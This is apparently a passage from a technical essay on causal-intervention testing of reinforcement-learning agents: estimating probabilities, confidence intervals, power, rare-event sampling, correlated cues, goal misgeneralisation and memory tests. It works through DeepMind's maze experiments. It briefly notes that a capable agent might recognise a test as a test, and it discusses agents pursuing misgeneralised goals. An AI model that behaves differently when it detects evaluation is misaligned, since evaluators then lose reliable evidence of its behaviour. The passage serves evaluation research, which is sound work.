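The start state is the easiest thing to change, because the agent's memory holds nothing from the episode yet. But an edit can still change too much or too little. In the maze with a reward pill, the tile under the pill ends the episode, so an analyst who moves the pill has to move that tile too, or the episode will continue after the agent collects the pill. The notebook changes the floor from grass to sand by replacing five tiles, but one of its two mazes has a sixth, at the end of the arm without the pill, which keeps its old type. The agent sees the whole maze and could have reacted to this tile. It probably did not, since in the published results the agent tested in that maze acted according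 to the floor type in about 99% of cases, with or without the change.

The analyst also has to check whether the agent could ever reach the new state without the intervention. In DeepMind's room with a key and a locked door, the agent's observation does not show whether it is carrying the key. If the analyst removes the key before the first step, the agent sees what it would normally see only after picking the key up, and may head straight for a door it can't open. The analyst can search undisturbed rollouts to see whether a state occurs naturally. If it doesn't, the result describes how the agent reacts to an unfamiliar situation, which may not be what the analyst wanted to know. A more capable agent might also recognise the situation as a test.

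When the analyst edits the environment mid-episode, the Agent Debugger redraws the board and gives the agent a new observation, but leaves the agent's memory unchanged. If the pill moves from left to right at step 3, for example, the memory may still carry traces of the pill on the left. This is useful for testing memory, but it can confound a test of how the agent responds to a pill on the right. In that case, the analyst should also make the change at the first step and compare the results.

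An intervention can change the agent's observation without changing the environment. For example, the agent might see a pill in the left arm when the real one is in the right. The simulator redraws the true board at the next step, so the false pill disappears unless the analyst repeats the change at every step.

When the analyst forces an action, the agent still processes its observation, updates its memory and draws its own action, which the simulator then replaces. The networks in these experiments take only the board as input, so the agent can detect the replacement only from what it sees next. Some other agents also take their last action as input, and the analyst must check whether they receive the action they drew or the forced one. Forced steps obey the rules of the maze, whereas moving the agent across the corridor in a single move would show it a jump that no action can produce.

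Replacing the agent's memory goes beyond a black-box test, which uses only inputs and outputs. Resetting the memory to its starting value mid-episode puts the agent in a state it otherwise occupies only at the first step, so it may behave oddly. Copying the memory from the same step of another run, perhaps one with the other cue, is less likely to cause this.

### The estimate and its ceiling

Déletang and colleagues estimate each unknown probability with a flat Dirichlet prior, which treats all possible values of the probability as equally likely before the first run. With two outcomes and a success probability p, k successes in n runs have a likelihood proportional to p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k). Under a flat prior, the posterior distribution of p has the same shape, and its mean is the estimate:

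```
two outcomes:   (k + 1) / (n + 2)
m outcomes:     (k + 1) / (n + m)
```

This estimate is the plain frequency after adding one imaginary run for each possible outcome. With two possible outcomes and no runs, it is 0.5, which could be mistaken for a finding but comes entirely from the prior. The notebook uses plain frequencies instead, so when a condition never occurs, it divides zero by zero and prints "not a number", which is harder to overlook.

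The imaginary runs also mean that the estimate can never reach 1:

| Runs, all successful | Estimate | Failure rate still possible (95% upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 0.996 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.998 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.3% |

In the DeepMind report's tables, 0.996 appears 14 times and 0.998 twice. The value 0.996 is probably the highest estimate that about 250 runs can give, reached when none of them fail, rather than a sign of four failures in 1,000 runs. Most of the estimates come from 1,000 rollouts, and four equal groups would have 250 each. Two groups would have 500 each, for which the highest estimate is 0.998. This is an inference, because the researchers did not publish the counts, and 499 successes in 500 runs would also give 0.996. But a shared maximum explains the repetition better than separate coincidences do.

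### Intervals for one probability and for a difference

Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not quantify the uncertainty in their models. They warn that estimates from a limited number of rollouts may understate the probability of failures, and recommend adding confidence intervals.

If an agent's true failure rate is f, the probability that it succeeds in all 250 runs is (1 − f)^250. This falls to 5% at f = 0.012, so after 250 straight successes, 1.2% is the highest failure rate compatible with the data at the 95% level. An agent with that rate would fail about 12,000 times in a million episodes.

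In other cases the Wilson interval works well. With p for the observed frequency and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

```
         p + z²/(2n)  ±  z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) )
         -----------------------------------------------
                          1 + z²/n
```

The better-known formula p ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n) is unreliable when p is near 0 or 1. For 250 successes in 250 runs, it gives an interval of zero width, as if failure were impossible, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.985 to 1. A Bayesian alternative is to take the interval from the posterior distribution, which for two outcomes with a uniform prior is a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. For the same data, the central 95% interval also starts at 0.985.

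Most causal questions concern a difference between two interventions. A method due to Robert Newcombe combines two Wilson intervals. If the first frequency is p₁ with limits l₁ and u₁, and the second is p₂ with limits l₂ and u₂, the limits for the difference are:

```
lower:  (p₁ − p₂) − √( (p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)² )
upper:  (p₁ − p₂) + √( (u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)² )
```

In DeepMind's pick-up experiment, for example, Déletang and colleagues trained an agent to collect a reward in a square room, always placing the reward in the southern quadrant. They then moved the reward to other quadrants. The agent's estimated probability of collecting it was 0.986 in the south, 0.711 in the west, 0.507 in the east and 0.230 in the north. They observe that success falls with distance from the south.

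The experiment used 1,000 rollouts with the reward moved. Assuming about 250 per quadrant, the Wilson intervals are 0.65 to 0.76 for the west and 0.45 to 0.57 for the east. The difference of 0.204 has an interval from 0.12 to 0.29, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Distance cannot explain it either, because the two quadrants are equally far from the southern one. In the notebook's version, the agent starts in the north and fails most often there, so its failures are not simply due to the reward being far away.

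### How many runs to plan for

Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. For two independent branches, the number of runs needed in each is approximately:

```
n  =  c · ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₁ − p₂)²

c = 7.85 for 80% power,  c = 10.51 for 90% power  (two-sided test at the 5% level)
```

For a difference of 0.05 this gives:

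| True probabilities in the two branches | Runs per branch, 80% power | Runs per branch, 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.55 | 1,562 | 2,091 |
| 0.70 and 0.75 | 1,248 | 1,671 |
| 0.90 and 0.95 | 432 | 578 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. When probabilities are near 0.5, an analyst can expect to detect differences of about 0.125 or more with 250 runs per branch, and about 0.2 or more with the notebook's 100. That is enough to distinguish agents that behave in completely different ways, as most of DeepMind's pairs do, but not to detect a slight preference.

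Tests of language-model agents often use far fewer trials than this. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark that puts multimodal agents through behavioural experiments, includes a test for a preference that people show 68% of the time, against a chance level of 50%. Detecting it with 80% power takes about fifty trials, but the first version of the benchmark allots six. A null result on so few trials is weak evidence that an agent lacks the preference. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) notes that many agent benchmarks report a single run per agent, with no confidence interval.

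The number of runs needed also depends on what counts as one run. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), about 9 runs per agent are enough to detect a two-percentage-point improvement with 80% power, and 36 are enough to detect a one-point improvement. These figures are much smaller than those in the table above because a run in that paper appears to be a pass through an entire benchmark, whose score already averages over many tasks. They do not apply to single rollouts that end in success or failure.

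All these formulas assume independent runs. Suppose an agent runs ten times in each of 100 layouts, with a different agent seed each time. Runs in the same layout tend to end the same way. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between layouts. If it is 0.5, the 1,000 runs carry about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 180 independent ones. If the agent is nearly deterministic, they carry little more information than 100 independent runs. New layouts are therefore usually a better use of computing time than new agent seeds. *CogArena* raises a similar concern about successive trials within one session, where agents violate the independence assumption more than human participants do. A re-analysis of 920 of its tests to check for this changed 5.5% of the grades but did not change the ranking of models.

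### Sharing seeds across branches

Dependence between runs can also make comparisons more precise. The notebook uses the same 100 seeded start states for every intervention, so each run with the pill on the left is paired with a run that has the pill on the right but the same floor and random draws. Much of the random variation is then common to both runs and cancels when we compare them.

Let b be the share of pairs in which only the first branch succeeds, and c the share in which only the second does. The estimated difference is b − c, and its variance over n pairs is:

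```
( b + c − (b − c)² ) / n
```

If the true probabilities are 0.95 and 0.90, with b = 0.06 and c = 0.01, the variance is 0.0675/n, compared with 0.1375/n for independent runs. The analyst then needs 212 pairs for 80% power, instead of 432 runs in each branch. The interval for the difference also has to account for the pairing, because Newcombe's formula above treats the branches as independent and would usually give too wide an interval.

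The saving depends on both branches using the same random numbers at each step. In the Agent Debugger, the agent draws an action at every step, even when the simulator then replaces it, so the random numbers at step 7 match across branches whatever happened at step 3. If a forced step skipped the draw, every later draw would shift by one place. The comparison would still be valid but would lose much of the gain in precision.

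### Rare outcomes

To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails no more than once in 10,000 episodes, an analyst needs about 30,000 episodes without a failure. Measuring a failure rate of one in 10,000 to within about 10% takes roughly a million episodes. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that rare but severe failures can start to matter in practice once a model is used on a large scale.

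Importance sampling makes the rare outcome more common and then corrects for having done so. The analyst draws runs x from an altered distribution q instead of the real distribution p and weights each by the ratio of the two probabilities. With h(x) equal to 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise, the estimate is:

```
(1/N) · Σ  h(x) · p(x) / q(x)
```

Suppose an agent falls into lava only if it slips at two junctions, each with a probability of 0.01. The analyst changes the policy so that it slips with a probability of 0.5 at each. A quarter of the runs now end in lava, and each of these is weighted by the ratio of its probability under the original policy to its probability under the changed one, which is (0.01/0.5)² = 0.0004. The environment's transition probabilities cancel from this ratio because only the policy has changed. The estimate is about 0.25 × 0.0004 = 0.0001, and around 300 runs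 give the precision that would take a million runs of the original policy.

The method requires the agent's action probabilities, which a black-box test does not supply. Without them, a tester can instead oversample rare layouts if the environment's own probabilities are known. The altered policy must also cover every route to the failure. If there is a second way into the lava that the altered policy hardly ever takes, most samples will miss it and the estimate will usually be too low.

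*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the probability that an automatic classifier will label a language model's reply to a fixed query as harmful. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), this work obtains the altered distribution by steering the model's internal activations towards unsafe replies, and needs far fewer samples than direct counting. The estimate still depends on the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, the method cannot measure a true rate of one harmful reply in a hundred thousand.

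A second approach, splitting, breaks a rare event into stages that are less rare. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) writes the probability as a product:

```
P(failure)  =  P(stage 1) · P(stage 2 | stage 1) · ... · P(failure | last stage)
```

In the lava example, 10,000 runs would produce about 100 first slips. The analyst saves the complete state after each slip and restarts from it 100 times, which gives another 10,000 partial runs and about 100 falls into lava. The estimate is again 0.01 × 0.01, with a relative error of roughly 14% if the restarts are independent. Direct sampling would need about half a million runs for the same precision. Each restart needs a new agent seed, because reusing the old one would produce the same continuation all 100 times.

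Splitting only requires that testers can save and restart a simulation and measure its progress towards the failure, so it suits black-box tests of agents in simulators. Text is harder because it changes in discrete steps. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* therefore searches the space of the model's activations. Liu and colleagues work directly on the text and sample only from the original model, periodically shifting samples towards partial replies that seem more likely to end in the rare event. In their tests on safety-related tasks, this was more efficient and reliable than direct sampling.

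*SCARCE* (2026) contrasts two earlier methods, which estimate different probabilities. Wu and Hilton estimate how often a model produces a particular rare token over a fixed distribution of prompts, and have to retune their altered distribution for each behaviour. Jones and colleagues measure how likely each of many queries is to elicit a behaviour, fit a curve to the extreme values, and extrapolate to a much larger number of queries. This can estimate rates too low to measure by sampling in practice, but it relies on the curve keeping its shape beyond the data.

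## Finding which of several correlated cues an agent follows

An agent that always reaches its reward may be following the reward itself or something that has always appeared alongside it. Déletang and colleagues designed the "grass-sand" experiment to distinguish the two. The agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze and has to collect a reward pill at the end of one arm. Reaching the end of either arm ends the episode. The floor is either grass or sand, and in the ordinary mazes the pill is always on the left with one floor type and on the right with the other. The researchers trained agent A only on these ordinary mazes, and agent B on all four combinations of floor and pill position.

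To test the agents, they picked one of the two ordinary mazes at random and then decided at random whether to move the pill to the other arm. They also changed the floor at random, to see whether the agents responded to that instead. The estimates come from 1,000 rollouts:

| Probability that the agent ends | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| on the left, pill observed on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
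| on the right, pill observed on the right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| on the left, pill set to the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| on the right, pill set to the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| on the left, floor set to grass | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| on the right, floor set to sand | 0.987 | 0.497 |

Moving the pill from left to right changes agent A's probability of ending on the left by only 0.009, from 0.536 to 1 − 0.473 = 0.527. For B it changes by 0.992. Switching the floor from sand to grass raises the probability of ending on the left by 0.983 for A and by 0.012 for B. A's values of 0.536 and 0.527 probably differ from 0.5 because about 53% of the sampled mazes happened to have a grass floor.

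The DeepMind report labels the floors inconsistently. In its description of the training, A's mazes paired sand with the left and grass with the right, but in the results A goes left on grass, so the labels must be swapped in one of the two places. A follows the floor either way. The calculations below pair grass with the left, as the results do.

### The adjustment formula

The causal model for this maze has four variables. R is the side of the pill, F is the floor type and T is the arm where the agent ends. C is an unobserved common cause of R and F, in this case whatever rule paired floors with pill positions when someone built the mazes. The arrows are C → R, C → F, R → T and F → T, so the probability of any combination of values is:

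```
P(c) · P(r | c) · P(f | c) · P(t | f, r)
```

Setting the pill by force deletes its own factor, P(r | c). Summing over the unobserved C then gives these weights for each floor type:

```
observed:  Σ_c  P(c) · P(R = l | c) · P(f | c) / P(R = l)  =  P(F = f | R = l)
forced:    Σ_c  P(c) · P(f | c)                            =  P(F = f)
```

The full expressions have the same form as in the corridor example, with the floor in place of the cue. The second is known as the adjustment formula:

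```
P(T = l | R = l)      =  Σ_f  P(T = l | F = f, R = l) · P(F = f | R = l)
P(T = l | do(R = l))  =  Σ_f  P(T = l | F = f, R = l) · P(F = f)
```

An idealised agent A always goes left on grass and right on sand. When the pill is on the left in an ordinary maze, the floor is always grass, so conditioning gives a probability of going left of 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The adjustment formula weights both floors by a half and gives 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5. An idealised agent B goes left on either floor, so both formulas give 1.

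The formula is useful when the intervened runs are unevenly distributed. Suppose the analyst moves the pill in only 10% of 1,000 runs. The pill is then on the left in 500 runs, of which 450 have a grass floor and 50 have sand. Agent A ends on the left in 450 of the 500, so an analyst who only counted would conclude that it usually follows the pill. Weighting the two floors equally lowers the estimate from 0.9 to 0.5. If the analyst moves the pill in half of all runs, as the DeepMind researchers did, the floor and the pill are independent in the combined data, and counting gives the interventional probability without the formula.

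Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, derive the same formula for medical data and list three assumptions behind it. Consistency means that a value has the same effect whether it arises naturally or is set by intervention. Exchangeability, in the maze, means that runs with the same floor but different pill positions do not differ in any other relevant way. If the walls also had a colour that tended to match the pill, adjusting for the floor alone would attribute the colour's effect to the pill. Moving the pill at random without changing the walls would avoid this. Positivity, or overlap, means that every combination of values the formula needs must occur.

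### Empty cells

The ordinary mazes violate overlap. With 500 runs of each and two agents that never make a mistake, the counts would be:

| Floor and pill | Runs per agent | A ends on the left | B ends on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass, pill on the left | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Sand, pill on the right | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Grass, pill on the right | 0 | unknown | unknown |
| Sand, pill on the left | 0 | unknown | unknown |

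The formula for P(T = l | do(R = l)) includes the probability that the agent goes left on sand with the pill on the left. There are no such runs, so we use 0.5, from a flat prior. The grass runs give 501/502 = 0.998, so the result for both agents is 0.5 × 0.998 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.749, which is far from the true value for either. Without the prior, the missing probability could be anything from 0 to 1, and the result anything from about 0.5 to 1. Agent A is at the bottom of this range and agent B is at the top. Another million undisturbed runs would not narrow it. The evidence that distinguishes the agents comes from the forced runs, which fill the empty cells, and the formula only combines that evidence.

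Zivich and colleagues distinguish two reasons for an empty cell. In their example, all 15 people in one group took a certain action, such as a treatment, so there is nobody in that group to compare them with. One possible reason is that people in this group can never go without it. More data will not help in that case, and the researcher has to leave the group out, report only bounds, or ask a different question. The other is that some people in the group do go without it, but the sample missed them. If 1% do, a sample of 15 would miss them 86% of the time. A larger sample may then fill the cell, or a statistical model can estimate it from the other groups if its assumptions are right. Researchers cannot tell from the data alone which reason applies.

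A model of this kind could not separate the effects of floor and pill in the undisturbed maze runs, because the two always change together. If it treated the effects as additive, it could estimate only their sum. But unlike an epidemiologist, someone studying a simulated agent can build a sand maze with the pill on the left and run the agent in it.

### Moving the reward around a room

In the "pick-up" experiment discussed earlier, the DeepMind researchers trained one agent with the reward in the south of the room and a second with the reward anywhere in the room. In tests with the reward in the south, the first agent succeeded with a probability of 0.965 and the second with 0.988, so both seemed competent.

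When the researchers moved the reward by intervention, the broadly trained agent succeeded with a probability of at least 0.985 in every quadrant. The southern-trained agent averaged 0.61 over the four quadrants, but only 0.230 in the north, which the average alone would not show. Testing every position is usually impractical, so the researchers recommend dividing the room into regions, estimating success in each, and subdividing where more detail is needed.

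These figures do not show what the southern-trained agent did when it failed. It may have walked to the south out of habit, wandered, or got stuck. Some of its successes may be accidental, because an agent that ignores the reward will sometimes walk over it. An analyst can estimate how often this happens by recording the agent's paths with the reward invisible and counting how many cross the tile where it would have been.

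### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Researchers had already met the problem of correlated cues in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with two networks that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network with the unmasked images learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings well because a driver who is braking usually continues for a while. On the road, however, the light stays off until the network brakes, so this network drives worse than the other despite having more information.

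Testing the network on unseen recordings will not expose this mistake, because they contain the same correlation. De Haan and colleagues demonstrated it by adding the previous action to a policy's observations in several control tasks and video games. In Pong, the extra information improved the policy's predictions of the expert's actions but lowered its score when it played. They also cite driving experiments by Wang and colleagues in which a policy given the car's past positions predicted the expert better than one without them, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

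Intervention can show which features an expert responds to. With n features there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, or 1,024 for ten features. One method trains a single network while masking random subsets of its inputs, so that it learns a policy for every subset. The next step is either to run some of these policies and compare their rewards, or to ask the expert what to do in states where the policies' actions differ most. A simple linear model relates the results to the features included, so not every subset has to be tested.

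### Goal misgeneralisation

In reinforcement learning, the problem can arise even when the reward is exactly what the designer wanted. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, where it had to get past obstacles to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they placed the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on. Getting stuck would instead be a failure of capability. Agent A in the grass-sand maze shows goal misgeneralisation, because it walks competently to the wrong arm.

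Moving the coin showed that the agent was following something else, which might have been a learned tendency to move right or to go to the wall at the end of every level. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by making the wall permeable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, and kept moving right. In another test, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape for this agent.

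Breaking the correlation during training can prevent an agent from learning to follow the wrong cue. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, but 2% is not always enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained simulated mice to find cheese that usually lay in the top-left corner of a maze. When they drew levels at random from a fixed mix, the mice learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. A second environment had a similar threshold, while in a third about 1% was enough.

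They also prove that rare exceptions may fail to correct an agent. Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of levels and the most a mouse can earn per level is 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 per level on average, so training that stops once the average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible can produce this mouse. The proof does not establish how likely this is.

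### Tests on robots and language models

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) concludes that scores above 90% on the standard LIBERO benchmark largely reflect memorised responses to fixed scenes. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes seven aspects of the benchmark's scenes. OpenVLA, a widely used model, succeeded in 34.8% of trials with a changed background and in only 0.8% with a changed camera position. Newer models do better on the same tests, and the best of the fourteen listed in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) has a total score of 84.6%.

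A robot that scores poorly after a camera change may have been using the camera angle as a cue, or it may have been unable to locate the objects. A test in which the cues point to different actions is more informative. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that has to pull a book from a shelf. It should pull vertically if another book lies on top, and horizontally otherwise. In the training data, horizontal pulls were more common against a white background. When tested against white, the robot often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, which then fell, and it succeeded in only 44% of trials. After the researchers rebalanced the training data, it succeeded in 84%.

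A robot that ignores the background may also be ignoring the task. For example, an agent that always turned left in the grass-sand maze would pass any test of whether the floor affects it. *PerturBot* (2026) therefore proposes a measure that requires the robot's action to stay the same when irrelevant details change and to change when the relevant evidence does.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B on grids described in text. The model had to reach a goal square, and some grids contained a key that was useless because there was no door. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. On a grid with two equally short routes, it took the one with the key 67.3% of the time. It might favour that side anyway, so before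 attributing this to the key, an analyst has to check how often the model takes the same route when the key is absent. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, but with about 100 runs of each, this difference could easily be due to chance.

### Thinking of the cue

An analyst can intervene only on cues that someone has thought of. Déletang and colleagues could see that the floor type correlated with the pill's location, but they do not expect visual inspection to work in general and find it unclear how to automate the search.

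The intended cue is the easiest one to test first, because the analyst already knows what it is. Moving the pill would have shown that agent A does not follow it, even to an analyst who had never noticed the floor. A's choice of arm would then have looked random to that analyst. Sorting the same runs by every recorded feature would have revealed the link to the floor, since A's choices match it almost perfectly. With a hundred irrelevant features, about five would pass a test at the 5% level by chance, so the analyst should confirm any match by forcing the feature in new runs.

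When there are many candidates, the analyst can test several at once. Suppose 16 features each have one value that went with the left arm in training and another that went with the right. The analyst sets eight to their "left" values and eight to their "right" values, and the agent's choice eliminates half of them. If a single feature drives the choice and the agent makes no mistakes, four mazes are enough to identify it, each splitting the remaining candidates in half. If the agent responds to a combination of features, the method can give the wrong answer.

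Some changes test a whole class of cues at once, so the experimenter doesn't have to list them. Arghal and colleagues mirrored, rotated and transposed their grids, and swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the language model's performance, which is evidence against rules such as "go to the top right corner". The CoinRun agent, by contrast, would probably have failed in a mirrored level.

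How an agent learned can also suggest which cues it follows. An agent that sees a record of its past is likely to copy its previous action, and *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) targets that cue. It notes that de Haan and colleagues had inserted the misleading feature into their simplified environments by hand. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to identify confusing observations and then masks them, without needing the causal graph in advance. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look while performing a task to steer the learner towards relevant parts of the image.

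Another approach is to search for failures first and look for the cue afterwards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an automated adversary to select training levels with high regret, where the agent earns much less than the best possible policy would. If a mouse always goes to the corner, levels with the cheese elsewhere have high regret, so the adversary selects them more often, even if nobody has identified the corner as the problem. This made training more robust in most of their tests. However, the adversary needs a reliable reward and a way to reach the levels that reveal the failure, and it did poorly in one environment where it had to estimate the best possible reward from the agent's own attempts.

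An analyst could run a similar search on a trained agent and then examine what its failures have in common. For one maze layout, Abdel Sadek and colleagues mapped performance across 122 cheese positions, which shows where a mouse fails in far more detail than four quadrants can.

Even a successful test rules out only the cues that it separated from the intended one. Agent B goes to the pill whatever the floor, but the grass-sand experiment never separated the pill's colour from its shape, so B might go just as readily to a different object of the same colour.

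## Testing for memory and tracing the path to a decision

In the grass-sand maze, the agent can still see the floor and the pill when it chooses an arm. In other tasks, the decisive cue disappears well before the decision, so the agent has to retain the information until then. It may keep the information in its memory or outside it, for example by walking along the left wall after one cue and the right wall after the other. The two strategies look the same as long as nobody disturbs the agent.

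### The floor-memory experiment

Déletang and colleagues compared two agents in "floor-memory", the corridor maze with a grass or sand tile at its entrance. The tile shows which arm holds the reward. The agents see only the tiles next to them, so this tile is soon out of sight. Agent a has a recurrent layer, which passes information from one step to the next. Agent b has no such layer, so its action depends only on what it sees at that moment. In half the runs, the researchers pushed the agent to the opposite wall after three steps and then let it carry on.

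| Probability that the agent | Agent a | Agent b |
|---|---|---|
| ends on the left after grass | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| ends on the right after sand | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| walks on the left after grass | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| walks on the right after sand | 0.996 | 0.985 |
| ends on the left after grass and a push to the right | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| ends on the right after sand and a push to the left | 0.996 | 0.004 |

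Without the push, both agents succeed and walk on the side where the reward is. Agent a's position therefore indicates the cue as reliably as agent b's, but only b depends on its position. The value 0.004 is the lowest estimate possible with about 250 runs, so b probably never reached the correct arm in those runs.

The graph has two routes from the cue F to the final arm T, one through the position P and one around it:

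```
F → P → T
F → T
```

The push removes the arrow F → P, so if the final arm still depends on the cue, the dependence must run through F → T. Agent a has this arrow, but in agent b it is missing or very weak. The push also shows that P → T is strong for b and has no visible effect for a.

To measure F → T, an analyst compares the two cues at the same forced position:

```
P(T = left | do(P = right), F = grass)  −  P(T = left | do(P = right), F = sand)
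```

The published table contains only pushes to the opposite wall, so the second term must come from undisturbed sand runs, in which the agent nearly always walks on the right. The difference is 0.996 − 0.004 = 0.992 for agent a and 0.107 − 0.023 = 0.084 for agent b. The result for agent b is odd, because a network without memory should behave the same at the right-hand wall whichever cue it saw earlier. Each figure comes from about 250 runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. More likely, "right half of the corridor" is too coarse a value, and the push left the agent on a different tile from the one it normally uses. Pushing the agent to the right after both cues would remove the discrepancy.

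### Ruling out other places to store the cue

The cue can influence a later action only through the agent's memory state or through something the agent observes later. If nothing the agent observes after the push depends on the cue, and it still picks the correct arm, it must hold the information in its memory state. This conclusion is justified only if the analyst has ruled out every external store of that information.

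The push overwrites the agent's position, but other sources of information may remain. The cue tile could still be in view, or the reward could come into view just before the junction. In environments where agents have a heading, the heading can encode which cue the agent saw. Timing can too, if the agent walks faster after one cue and something in the environment changes over time. An agent that receives its last action as an input can also use it to carry information for one step, and the push erases that information only if the simulator gives the agent the forced action as its last action.

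Traces on the ground may also serve as an agent's memory. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, define an artifact as an observation which guarantees that some other observation occurred earlier. A reader who sees a folded page corner, for example, knows that she has been there before. They prove that if an agent's history contains an artifact, at least one observation can be removed from the history without losing any information about the next observation.

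In their experiments, agents searched a grid for a goal, and some could see a path. A simple learner with 16 weights per action that could see the shortest path earned more reward than one with 64 that saw no path. The experimenters had drawn that path, so it was more like a signpost than a memory. In another experiment, the path formed as the agent moved, which is closer to the corridor problem. If agent b left visible footprints, it might follow them back to the first wall after a push, and an analyst would wrongly credit it with internal memory.

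Some designers deliberately give agents external memory. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, the agent reads a set of memory bits along with its observations and changes them through extra actions. *The act of remembering* (2020) formalises such memory as part of an enlarged environment. By this definition, notes that a language-model agent saves to a file are external memory. An analyst can test whether the agent relies on them by editing the file between two steps.

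The exclusion is easier in a simulator, because the analyst can record exactly what the agent observes. Suppose the first observation after the push and every other input are identical for both cues. If the agent's action probabilities at that step still differ between the cues, the difference can only come from its internal state. Finding where in the network that memory sits requires tests of the agent's internals.

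### Agents that can remember but use their position anyway

An agent that fails the push test may still have internal memory. Carvalho and Nolfi (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, used an evolutionary algorithm to develop simulated wheeled robots for a maze with two junctions. Two green signals in the first corridor showed which way to turn at each junction. One group of robots had networks that reacted only to current sensor readings. A second had internal neurons whose activity partly carried over from one moment to the next, and a third also had recurrent connections between those neurons.

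The best simple robot reached the right destination in 71.7% of trials, although it had no memory. Different signals led it to take different positions and orientations in the corridor, which then determined its turns. *Making the Environment an Informative Place* describes the same strategy and notes that the information stays available throughout the journey. From the robot's position and orientation shortly before the first junction, Carvalho and Nolfi could predict its destination with 84% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing among the four destinations. This result shows only an association, and an analyst could have predicted agent a's final arm from its position just as easily.

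They then moved the best robot of each type to a position and orientation that normally led somewhere else:

| Best robot of each type | Success when undisturbed | Response to being moved |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 71.7% | Followed the new position in 98% of cases |
| Internal neurons | 92.8% | Followed the new position in 98% of cases |
| Internal neurons with recurrent connections | 96.3% | Recovered in 60% of cases |

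The robot with internal neurons but no recurrent connections stored the signals in its position, even though it could have stored them internally. It used its internal state for other things, such as approaching the signals from a more consistent angle and filtering out noise. The 98% figure therefore does not show that the robot lacked internal state.

The recurrent robot used both stores, and the result depended on timing. When the researchers held it in place for one second after moving it, it recovered in only 20% of cases, and after three seconds it never did. Its internal record of the signals seems to have faded or been replaced by what it sensed at the new position. A push test should therefore specify how long the agent waits before it can act, because a long pause can hide a short-lived memory.

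Removing an agent's external memory during training does not necessarily lead it to develop internal memory. When Carvalho and Nolfi narrowed the corridors to 29 cm, the 17 cm wide robots could no longer encode the signals in their position. Most learned to reach only one of the four destinations.

### The key-door experiment

The corridor experiment tested whether the cue affected the final arm through the agent's position or by another route. Statisticians call this mediation analysis, and the variable in the middle, here the agent's position, is the mediator. Déletang and colleagues apply it to a decision in their "key-door" experiment. A room contains a key and a door with a reward behind it, and the door is open or closed at random. They trained agent A on rooms of both kinds and agent B only on rooms with a closed door. B always goes for the key first, while A appears to take the key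 only when it needs it.

The variables are the door D, whether the agent takes the key K, and whether it gets the reward R. The door can affect the reward directly, by blocking the way, and through the agent's decision about the key:

```
D → K → R
D → R
```

| Query | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, all runs | 0.977 | 0.991 |
| Reward, key observed taken | 0.974 | 0.993 |
| Reward, key observed not taken | 0.989 | 0.445 |
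| Reward, key set to taken | 0.979 | 0.993 |
| Reward, key set to not taken | 0.497 | 0.334 |
| Key taken, door set to closed | 0.998 | 0.998 |
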